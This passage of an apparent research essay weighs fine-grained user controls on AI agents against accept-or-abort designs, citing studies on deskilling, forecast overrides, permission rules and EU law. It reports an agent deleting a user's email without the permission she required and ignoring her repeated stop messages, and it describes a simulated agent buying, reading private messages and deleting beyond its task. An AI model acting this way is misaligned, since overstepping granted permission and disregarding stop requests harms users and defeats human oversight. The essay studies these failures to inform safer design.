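| The noise only | 47% | 120 seconds |
| Both | 54% | 153 seconds |

Collins and colleagues conclude that partial control helped and found no significant difference between partial and complete control. Stopping the noise but not the light is a fair parallel for refusing one of an agent's bookings and letting the rest go ahead. But people who could stop the noise also heard less of it, so the benefit may have come from the reduced noise rather than the control. The statistics are also unreliable. For two gaps of about 12 percentage points in proofreading, the paper reports test statistics of 1.82 and 11.15, and it gives nearly the same puzzle times for two different comparisons. The table justifies little more than running a better experiment.

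### Has anyone tested this on software?

If losing fine-grained controls makes AI users helpless, they should try less often to correct errors, even errors that matter to them. This should continue after the control returns, at least until they see a correction work. Hiroto and Seligman's results suggest that the passivity could also carry over to another product.

A search found no experiments that removed controls from an AI system or other software and then tested for these effects. Some may exist, particularly in older research on non-AI software.

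The closest test removed an AI assistant rather than fine-grained controls. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided. People who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

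The comparison was not quite fair, because Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with weak arithmetic could pass that test by copying GPT-5's answers. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. It also gave the unassisted group a sidebar of worked solutions and removed it when the other group lost the assistant. The gaps between the groups were smaller this time. People who had lost the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the other group, and skipped 10%, compared with 7%. The difference in skipping could easily be chance.

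In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers. They skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations skipped 5%. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but they chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask for hints may already be more determined.

Even if the effect on persistence is real, it isn't learned helplessness. That comes from finding that your actions make no difference, whereas these people found that typing "answer?" worked every time, until they could no longer do it. Skipping also didn't reduce their pay, which didn't depend on correct answers. The experiment suggests that a few minutes with a capable assistant may change how hard people try without it, which is a different concern from the loss of controls.

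Some evidence also suggests that a modest loss of control makes people try harder. Roth and Bootzin (1974) gave students random feedback on a series of problems, expecting them to become passive. In a later task, these students made more attempts to control an unpleasant event than students who had not received random feedback. They suggested that a little experience of this kind increases effort and a lot reduces it. If so, users should make more corrections just after a company removes a control, and a study that lasts an afternoon could miss the later decline or even find an increase.

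### Other reasons to leave an error alone

People often have good reasons not to correct a mistake. Let p₁ be the chance that an error gets fixed if the user tries, p₀ the chance that it gets fixed anyway, L the cost of leaving it, and c the cost of trying, including the time it takes. Trying is worthwhile when

(p₁ − p₀)L > c.

Seligman and Maier defined control as the difference in brackets. Suppose the wrong hotel night costs €90, a typed request has a 60% chance of fixing it, and nobody else will notice the mistake. Trying is worth €54, more than enough to justify ten minutes of typing and rereading. If dinner is 15 minutes later than the traveller would like, and fixing that is worth about €2 to them, trying is worth about €1.20 and most people would sensibly leave it.

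Removing direct editing raises c, because users have to describe the change and reread the plan. They will then fix fewer small errors without having become helpless. A helpless user wrongly believes that p₁ is still close to p₀. Researchers can't tell the two apart from usage records alone, because users make fewer corrections in both cases. They would have to restore an easy control, tell users about it and see what they do.

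| Explanation | What has changed | When an easy control returns | In another product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned helplessness | The user underestimates the chance of success | Few attempts until the user sees one succeed | Few attempts there too |
| Saving effort | Correcting costs more than it is worth | Attempts resume at once | Depends on how easy its controls are |
| Habituation | The user no longer looks closely | Little change unless something draws attention to the error | Attention recovers if the screens look different |
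| Resignation | The user sees the error but rightly expects this product to ignore corrections | Attempts resume once the user believes the news | Normal number of attempts |
| Switching products | The users who made the most corrections have left | Some of them return | They correct as much as before |
| Loss of skill | The user's attempts fail more often | Attempts continue, and practice improves them | Same difficulty with similar tasks |

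Resignation is the easiest of these to confuse with helplessness, since in both cases the user says there is no point in trying. But a resigned user is right about the product, and starts trying again when the product changes. Habituation differs from both because the user doesn't see the error, so restoring an edit button would help little.

When some users switch to another product, the average user can look more passive even if no individual has changed. Suppose 40 of a product's 100 users make five corrections a week and the other 60 make one. The average is 2.6. If the company removes a control and half of the 40 leave, the average among the remaining 80 falls to 2.0, a drop of 23%, although everyone who stayed behaves as before. Some users who complained about ChatGPT's editing limit threatened to leave, so a study of such a change would have to follow the same individuals over time,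 including those who go elsewhere.

When AI users stop trying, most seem more likely to be saving effort than to feel helpless. They still have a text box that often works, bad results usually do little harm, and they can try another product in minutes. Helplessness is more plausible for people who have to use one system at work, can't change its decisions and suffer real consequences from them.

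### Losing the skill

Users may also keep trying to step in but lose the ability to do it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an analysis of people who supervise industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to handle the rest, including failures of the automation. But operators who rarely run the plant by hand get worse at it, so they are out of practice when they have to take over, which is when the task is hardest. They also know less about what the plant is currently doing. Operators who controlled a process manually would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over from a failed computer doesn't have that time. Bainbridge argued that the most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training.

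Bainbridge's paper made an argument but reported no experiment. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of that argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions for a car journey with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after it failed. They had also lost some situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on). They still knew the basic facts but understood less well what those meant for the journey.

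The losses were smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where people kept some part in the decision. Endsley and Kiris attributed the losses to the shift from working something out to passively receiving it. This supports keeping users involved, but it supports fine-grained controls less strongly, because at some intermediate levels the system acted with the person's consent or unless the person vetoed it. Approving or refusing may preserve some awareness if people think about the decision. The experiment was far too short for anyone's skill to fade, so it is evidence only about awareness.

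Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation generally improved routine performance, but it worsened situation awareness and people's performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. An AI travel agent that picks the hotel is already choosing actions, even if its user can edit individual steps. If the paper is right about where the harm begins, most of it comes from delegating the choice, and removing an edit button adds less.

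Their method combined statistical significance levels, so it doesn't show how large the losses are. The pattern may also be weaker among experts. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off, as they reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020).

For AI, the best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible polyps. It looked only at examinations done without the system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% in the months after.

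A fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be chance, but the study doesn't show that the AI caused it. The two sets of patients may have differed. Critics also pointed out that the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would have helped. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) argues that before-and-after comparisons are rarely enough, because people also change over time without AI.

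Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also warn against treating every drop in unaided performance as damage. Someone who does sums more slowly without a calculator may be no worse at arithmetic than before and may just lack the tool. To show that a tool has changed people's abilities, researchers have to take people with different histories of using it and test them all without it, under the same conditions. Liu and colleagues did this with fractions. An earlier experiment also found that high-school students did worse at unaided mathematics after unrestricted practice with GPT-4, but Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report that this result depends on the statistical method. They found that a more structured AI tutor greatly improved performance during practice but made no detectable difference in the later exam.

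People can also learn an AI system's mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe medical trainees who practised with advice from a system that was consistently wrong about certain cases. They later made the same errors when working without it, although they did slightly better on cases where it had been right. A user who has learned an agent's errors would have trouble correcting them even with every control available, because the errors would look normal.

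Losing a skill matters only if someone will need it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes delegation as harmless when the system is reliable and the skill it replaces is seldom important. Forgetting how to compare hotel prices does a traveller little harm, but a programmer who can no longer read the code an agent writes cannot check it.

Finer controls could slow this loss by giving people regular practice, since a programmer who rewrites one faulty function does some of the work that the agent would do in a rerun. Nobody seems to have tested whether so little practice is enough. The colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt it, because if the doctors' skill did decline, it declined while they had full control of the procedure. They still guided the instrument and decided what to remove, and the AI only drew their attention to places on a screen.

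## When are users better off with fewer controls?

A fine-grained control helps only when people use it and their changes improve the result. Many people never use it, and some who use it make the result worse. A company that removes a control can therefore leave most of its users better off, even while others complain.

### The case for removal

Most people seem to leave settings as they find them, although the evidence is thin. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, mention earlier research in which Facebook users toured the site's control settings and were glad to learn about them, but declined to change most of them. Similarly, people in the Waypoint study and Barry and Hines's study mostly corrected an AI by typing a comment or a new message instead of editing directly. But many Claude Code users have written permission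 rules, so people do change a setting when it spares them a frequent annoyance.

A control that few people use still has drawbacks for everyone. It takes up room on the screen, makes menus longer to read, and has to keep working each time the company changes the product. ChatGPT's version arrows, for instance, seem to have been hard to combine with faster loading.

Suppose a share u of users work with a control, which saves each of them b minutes a week, and the control costs every user c minutes. Leaving aside the company's upkeep, it is worth having if

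ub > c.

If a control saves 2% of users ten minutes each, the average saving is 12 seconds per user. If it also delays everyone by 15 seconds through slower loading and longer menus, removing it saves time overall. If the delay is only five seconds, keeping the control saves time overall, so moving it to a settings page may be better than removing it. The average also hides large individual losses. A writer who keeps a whole book's discussions in one chat may lose far more than ten minutes, while everyone else gains a few seconds they won't notice. Companies know what share of their users use each control but seldom publish it.

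A stronger argument for removal is that users' changes can make good work worse. Suppose an agent gets a share e of its steps wrong, and the user corrects a share h of the wrong steps but spoils a share f of the right ones. The user's changes reduce the number of errors only if

eh > (1 − e)f.

As agents improve, users have to be more selective about what they change. Suppose a user corrects four out of five of an agent's wrong steps but also spoils some of the right ones. If the agent gets 5% of its steps wrong, the user reduces the total number of errors only if they spoil fewer than about one right step in 24. If the agent gets only 0.5% wrong, the limit is about one in 250. A traveller who sometimes misremembers dates could therefore improve a poor agent's bookings but make a good agent's worse.

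### Letting people adjust a forecast

Letting people change a system's output may be worthwhile even when their changes do harm, if they would otherwise refuse to use the system. People often stop relying on a forecasting formula once they learn that it makes mistakes, even when its mistakes are smaller than their own. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect formula when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

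In one experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. Most could choose to be paid based on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to take the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. When they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts, 73% chose it. The groups that could make changes had smaller errors and earned more.

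A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much they could change.

| Largest change allowed | People who chose the model | Average change among those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

People adjusted the forecasts by only about half to two-thirds of the amount they were allowed. In an earlier draft, Dietvorst and colleagues report that only 39% of those who could overrule ten forecasts in the first experiment overruled all ten.

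Nearly all of the improvement came from using the model rather than from changing its forecasts. In the first round of a third experiment, everyone had to use the model. People who couldn't change its forecasts did clearly better than those who could change them freely, and about as well as those who could change them by up to ten percentiles. In the second round, people chose their method. Those who relied on their own judgement were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who could change its forecasts by up to ten percentiles, and 20.3 for those who could change them freely.

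Combining these errors with the choices in the second experiment gives a rough estimate of the average error. If 47% of people use the unchanged model and the rest use their own judgement, the average error is 21.5. If 70% use the model with small changes, it falls to 19.9. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the extra 23% who stop relying on their own judgement. If the same 70% made unlimited changes instead, the average error would return to 21.5. The calculation mixes two groups of people, and those who chose a method may have differed in skill. In the first experiment, people who could adjust freely still did better than those with an all-or-nothing choice, because they all saw the model's forecast and most stayed fairly close to it.

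This argument for controls applies less to someone who already uses an AI agent. A traveller who can no longer edit the agent's plan may keep using the agent, and then whether they are better off depends only on whether their edits improved the plan. Adoption matters again if, without controls, the traveller would book everything by hand or switch to a worse product.

People who can adjust a model may also learn to adjust it less. In the third experiment, 30% of those who could adjust the model in the first round chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not. However, Dietvorst and colleagues point out that the people who couldn't adjust it had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how badly they would have done.

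### Is a little control enough?

The results in the table suggest that a company simplifying its product could remove most of a control without driving users away. Cutting the permitted change from ten percentiles to two had no detectable effect on how many people chose the model. In the third experiment, people were no less satisfied with limited changes than with unlimited ones.

But the same figures are a reason to leave users some control. Cutting the allowed adjustment from ten percentiles to two lowered the share who chose the model by about three percentage points, whereas cutting it from two to none lowered the share by 21. An accept-or-abort interface allows no adjustment either.

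Users' willingness to keep using a product is a poor measure of whether they have enough control over it. People who could move a forecast by two percentiles were about as willing to use the model as people who could move it by ten, although they could correct much less. If a model was off by 30 percentiles, a change of two would hardly help. A company that tracked only how many people used its product could shrink a control until it could no longer correct meaningful errors.

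The result extends only so far, because Dietvorst and colleagues tested no adjustment limits between zero and two percentiles or above ten in that experiment. They also studied forecasts, which can be nearly right, so a small change can help a little. Letting a traveller move check-in by two hours wouldn't help if the hotel was booked for the wrong night.

### Settings that do nothing

*The Illusion of Control*, by Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), found that people were more satisfied with their social media feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. One slider was supposed to adjust how popular the posts in a Twitter feed were, but it put them in random order. People often blamed themselves when the results didn't match what they expected. If people react this way to controls in general, the fact that they like a control is weak evidence that it helps them.

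Hsu and colleagues, who included Vaccaro, repeated the test with 762 American adults and found a much smaller effect, which they found again in a follow-up with 123 Twitter users. They also tested several explanations. Satisfaction rose only among people who used the slider, so the effect did not seem to come from people simply liking to have a control available. In Singer and Glass's noise experiment, by contrast, the button helped people who never pressed it, perhaps because people have more reason to want to escape a loud noise than a dull feed.

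*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* also suggests that people are harder to fool than the 2018 result implied. In its 17 experiments with 10,825 people, having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted when the options were equivalent. The complaints about ChatGPT's arrows are better evidence of a real loss than a purely psychological explanation would allow, especially since the people complaining described work they could no longer do.

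A setting that doesn't work can harm people who rely on it. Hsu and colleagues cite a Facebook setting that was supposed to restrict data to "Friends Only", while the company kept sharing the data with outside apps that those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. A company should fix or remove such a setting. If it is removed, users at least know that they don't have the protection.

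### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Predicting students' ranks was an artificial task, and the people doing it knew nothing that the model didn't. At work, people who override a system often have information it lacks. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. Software produced each forecast, and planners could then change it, for example if they knew a promotion was coming.

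On average, the planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate in three of the four companies. Larger changes tended to help more, while smaller ones often made the forecasts worse. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the research, reports forecast errors for three manufacturers and a retailer. The errors are average percentages of actual sales, excluding the most extreme cases.

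| Planners' change | Error before | Error after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, the direction was right only about half the time, and the average error doubled. But the manufacturers' upward changes cut the median error from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very poor changes must have pulled the average up. The measure also penalizes forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low, because only a forecast that is too high can be wrong by more than 100% of actual sales.

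Larger changes went in the right direction more often, probably because planners made them when they had definite news. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, the larger half went in the right direction 74% of the time and the smaller half 55%. At the retailer, the figures were 61% and 36%. Fildes and colleagues recommend leaving the forecast alone when the information is weak.

That advice seems to contradict the experiments with students' ranks, where a tight limit on changes protected people from their own mistakes. At these companies, a tight limit would have blocked the large changes, which helped most, and allowed the small ones, which often hurt. The results probably differ because of what people knew. Someone with no extra information does best when allowed only small changes, or none, but someone who knows about next week's promotion may need to double the forecast. Dietvorst and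 colleagues acknowledge this and cite the sales forecasts as a case where their limits might not help.

### Managers who overrule tests and stock software

Hiring managers interview applicants, so they have information that a test lacks. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) nevertheless found that managers who overruled a test more often made worse hires on average.

One study looked at 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work, like data entry or call-centre jobs. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Half the workers left within 99 days, and the firms had to pay to train each replacement, so length of stay was a sensible measure of a good hire. Introducing the test increased length of stay by about 25%, even though managers could overrule the rating.

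Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Managers made about 22% of the exceptions open to them. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly ten percentage points) hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Firms also gained less from the test at locations with more exceptions.

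The study was observational, and some managers who appeared to overrule the test may not have done so. The firms' records did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have ignored the test. This explanation is less likely because the result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs.

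Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Green applicants hired this way stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Green applicants stayed 4% longer than yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. At the firms with data on output, the researchers found no sign that workers hired as exceptions made up for leaving sooner by working faster.

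These managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from a bad choice. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could limit exceptions and could also tell managers how their hires turn out. They caution that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled work, where a test captures less of what matters.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), compared the stock decisions of a car parts retailer's software with those of merchants who could override it. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They reduced it for mature and declining products but increased it for products whose sales were still growing.

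A likely reason is that the software had little sales history for newer products, while the merchants knew something about the market. For an old product, the software had years of data, and the merchants had little to add and were reluctant to drop it. The retailer would have done best by letting merchants overrule the software on growing products only. Removing every override would have eliminated the profitable ones too.

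### Rules in advance or a prompt each time

Supervising an agent involves a different kind of judgement, such as whether an action is part of the task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an August 2026 experiment in which people who could write rules stopped less overreach than people who couldn't. Users might reasonably want to write rules so that they can make these judgements in advance instead of answering a prompt each time.

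The analysis covered 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through one scripted day of email, an airport trip and evening tidying up. The agent attempted 18 actions, but the day's tasks required only 11. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. A second group answered prompts about only the ten actions that a model had picked out, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

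| | Approved each action | Model chose what to ask | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so they made few decisions in advance. As a result, they were prompted about 199 overreaching actions and approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreaching actions went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule, while "never" rules blocked 31.

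Some of the "ask" rules were reasonable hedges. "Never spend money" would have stopped the agent from booking the ride to the airport, which the task required. But no task that day required reading private information, so a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two cases of overreach without blocking any necessary work. Only ten of the 35 people chose that rule. People couldn't know this when they wrote their rules, because they hadn't seen what the agent would do.

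It isn't clear why the rule-writers approved so much when asked. Part of the gap could come from who got the prompts, because someone who had written "never" didn't see one. But that can't explain all of it, because even if the rule-writers would have refused every overreaching action that their rules settled, they would still have approved 133 of 245 (54%), compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already done the careful part, but the experiment didn't include a question about this.

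Recruitment adds some doubt because people were first assigned to the three groups at random, and more were later recruited for the rules group alone, which had only 16 usable participants until then. But in the original random sample, the gap between writing rules and approving each action was slightly larger, at 25 percentage points instead of 20. The gap between writing rules and letting a model choose the prompts is less certain, since it was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

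Some of the overreach may also have been welcome. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked it to, and some may have been glad of the $12 travel insurance. But the rule-writers approved 24 of the 56 overreaching actions that they had ruled out in a questionnaire before the session and later saw in a prompt.

The three groups' ratings of how much control they had did not differ reliably, so the rule-writers didn't notice that they had less protection. Like the MUSE users, who felt more in control but did no better, they would have been poor judges of which design served them best.

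The result favours a simpler interface, but only for a day like the one tested, with 18 prompts, no real money and about two minutes of decisions. Over a working week, approving each action might lose its advantage as people get used to the prompts, while a "never" rule would still block the thousandth attempt to read private messages. The experiment's evidence against rules applies mostly to the "ask" option, which let people feel cautious while they put off the decision.

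### What makes an override worth having

People have the best reason to override a system when they have information it lacks. Planners knew about promotions, merchants apparently knew about growing products, and a traveller knows that the river tour no longer appeals. The traveller's wishes also determine which choice is right. A company can use sales, length of stay or profit to prove a manager wrong, but nobody can prove that a traveller should have preferred the other restaurant. The evidence of harmful overrides therefore has little bearing on changes of taste, which are behind much of what people ask of a travel agent or a writing assistant.

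An obvious error is another good reason to override software, even for a user with no special knowledge. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe pricing software that offered a textbook for $23 million, and other software that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost some small vendors up to £100,000. A shopkeeper who could change one of those prices would have been very unlikely to make it worse. Such errors are easy to correct because the user can change the wrong step and leave the right ones alone. When a defect isn't visible, the user doesn't know which step is wrong, and someone who edits code on a vague suspicion may break a part that worked.

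People don't always learn from feedback which of their changes are improvements. At the manufacturers Fildes and colleagues studied, planners moved a forecast in the wrong direction 31.6% of the time. After a wrong move, their next change was wrong 33% of the time, so they seem to have learned nothing from the mistake. Fildes and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making harmful changes while a display showed that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Feedback may work better when people can see the effect of a single change instead of a running score.

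An edit button is easy to justify for the hotel booking in Porto. The traveller knows the arrival date, can see "Thursday" on the screen, and can check at once that the booking has moved to Friday. A setting for how long a model should reason is harder to justify. Users know whether they are in a hurry, but they can't see how much reasoning a question needs, and they rarely find out what the other setting would have produced.

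A bad change does less harm when the user can undo it. A retailer that raises a forecast and orders the stock has to live with the result, while a writer who rewrites a prompt and gets a worse answer loses only a minute if the earlier answer is still there. ChatGPT's version arrows let people return to the earlier answer and compare the two directly. The evidence that people often make things worse is therefore a reason to limit some changes, but also to keep the controls that reverse them.

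## What do law and design guidance require beyond a stop button?

Neither European law nor the best-known design guidance gives users a general right to change part of what an AI system does. The closest legal rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of systems the act classes as high-risk. The article requires more than a stop button, but a company could probably meet most of it with an interface that only lets people accept or refuse a result.

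### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". An overseer might be a recruiter who uses software to sort CVs.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Would accept-or-abort be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies | Only if the interface also shows what the system is doing |
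| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Yes, since this depends on warnings and training |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Only if the interface also helps to explain the output |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Probably, if the overseer can refuse before the output takes effect |
| (e) | Intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure | Yes, if the system halts in a safe state |

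Clauses (d) and (e) both join their options with "or". A company can therefore argue that refusing a result counts as disregarding it, and that a stop button makes any other form of intervention unnecessary.

How much this matters depends on what counts as "the output". Suppose software marks 30 exam papers and the teacher disagrees with one mark. A button that rejects all 30 marks satisfies clause (d) if the output is the whole set, but if each mark is an output, the teacher must be able to refuse that one alone. The text doesn't settle which reading is correct. It also lets the software's supplier leave some safeguards to the organisation that uses it, so a school rule that teachers enter the final marks themselves might be enough.

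The ability to "reverse" an output matters most when a system acts without prior approval. If a recruitment agent has already sent rejection emails to 200 applicants, it is too late to disregard the output. The overseer needs a way to withdraw or correct the emails, which a stop button doesn't provide.

The article can arguably be read more strictly, because it requires oversight to be effective and to match the system's risks and autonomy. A teacher who lets a wrong mark stand because the alternative is to re-mark 30 papers isn't overseeing the software very effectively. But a regulator or court would have to adopt that reading, and technical standards don't help yet. Under the act, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines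 in 2025 and have so far published one such standard, on quality management.

### Products outside the rule

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses that include scoring exams, sorting CVs, scoring credit, identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, and running safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery. General chat, coding and travel planning are not on the list, so Article 14 does not cover ChatGPT's version arrows or an agent that books the wrong hotel night. The article is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which losing a draft rarely threatens.

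The classification depends on use, so a company that built the same language model into a tool for ranking job applicants would have to comply. But the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, as the law firm Paul, Weiss reported in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

Most of the act's high-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law postponed them when it took effect six days earlier. Article 14 will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The missing standards were one reason for the delay.

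### Dismissing is not correcting

Design guidance comes closer to recommending fine-grained controls, but companies can ignore it. Microsoft (2019) published 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction, two of which separate dismissing an AI service from correcting it, a distinction missing from an accept-or-abort interface. Guideline 8 is to make unwanted AI services easy to dismiss or ignore, and Guideline 9 is to make it "easy to edit, refine, or recover" when the system is wrong.

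Microsoft illustrates dismissal with its survey tool, Forms, which suggests answer options below a question. A survey writer who doesn't want them can click an X or keep typing. Dismissal is enough for a suggestion because the writer has lost nothing. A traveller with one wrong hotel night needs a way to correct it, which is covered by guideline 9, on making the AI's mistakes easy to fix.

By this measure, OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT made two of the three actions in guideline 9 harder. The limit on editing old messages made it harder to "edit", and the loss of the arrows made it harder to "recover", though users could still "refine" an answer by typing. But Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* adds that the guidelines are not a simple checklist and that designers will have to trade some off against others. A product team could accept all 18 and still decide that faster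 loading mattered more than the arrows.

Newer guidance focuses instead on what agents may do and when they must ask for approval. In January 2026, Singapore's government launched a framework for organisations that use agents, announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* lists some of the framework's recommendations, including limits on an agent's autonomy, tools and data, and human approval at significant checkpoints. Asking for approval only at those checkpoints should reduce the fatigue that constant prompts cause, but these measures don't help users correct the agent's work.

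### Four messages in three minutes

Summer Yue, the Meta alignment director whose OpenClaw agent deleted her email in bulk, had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and then wait for her permission. In her account, which Willison reproduced on 23 February 2026, she says this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens a long conversation to make room for more, and her instruction to wait was lost.

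Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 PM she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one annotated with a plan to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini where it was working. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent that she couldn't stop it "until I killed all the processes on the host."

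Yue's account explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it ignored her. The notes for a test version released just afterwards list "stop openclaw" and the exact message "do not do that" as new phrases that abort a run (OpenClaw, 2026), so the software had probably been passing those two messages to the model as ordinary conversation. A bare "stop" might have worked, since the notes describe adding to an existing list.

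If so, Yue had a stop control but didn't know the words that triggered it. The longer list makes users more likely to guess a phrase that works, but the matching is still strict, and a message like "stop deleting my inbox" may well go to the model as another instruction. A visible button would avoid this problem.

### What a stop control has to do

A stop control has to act on the running process without relying on the model, which can misread a message or lose it during compaction. By default, a message sent during an OpenClaw run steers the agent, and OpenClaw's *Command queue* explains that the built-in agent receives it only after the current tool calls have finished. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* warns that a plain-language request to stop doesn't confirm that the run has stopped. The command `/stop` takes a separate path and reports whether the cancellation worked. Both documents date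 from after Yue's accident, so they can't establish what her version did, but they describe the distinction she needed between messaging the agent and cancelling the run.

The control also has to stop whatever the agent has started. In OpenClaw, if a user interrupts the agent while it waits for a background command, the command keeps running. Since September 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes*, eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart. This helps after a crash, but a system with this feature must not mistake a task the user stopped for one that was cut off accidentally.

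Speed matters because the damage continues until the stop takes effect. If the stop takes d seconds, an agent that performs r actions a second will perform another r × d actions. Assuming two deletions a second, the agent would delete 120 emails while the user spent a minute getting to another computer, but only four if a phone button stopped it in two seconds. A stop that waits for the current step to finish is fast enough when steps are short, but it can't interrupt a single command that loops through the whole inbox.

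Stopping instantly can do damage too. An agent stopped halfway through moving a folder may leave some files in each place, and one stopped during a payment may leave the user unsure whether the money was sent. For such actions, the software should finish the step or roll it back before it halts. OpenClaw now has a "Send now" link that interrupts some running tools, delivers the user's correction and lets the run continue. When a tool can't stop safely, the interface doesn't show the link and displays the reason for the wait.

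As on flight 302, stopping also doesn't undo what has already happened. To recover deleted email, for example, the user needs a bin that the agent has no permission to empty. Article 14's "safe state" may not require this, because an agent that stops after deleting half an inbox is already safe in the sense that it endangers nobody.

### Between full control and none

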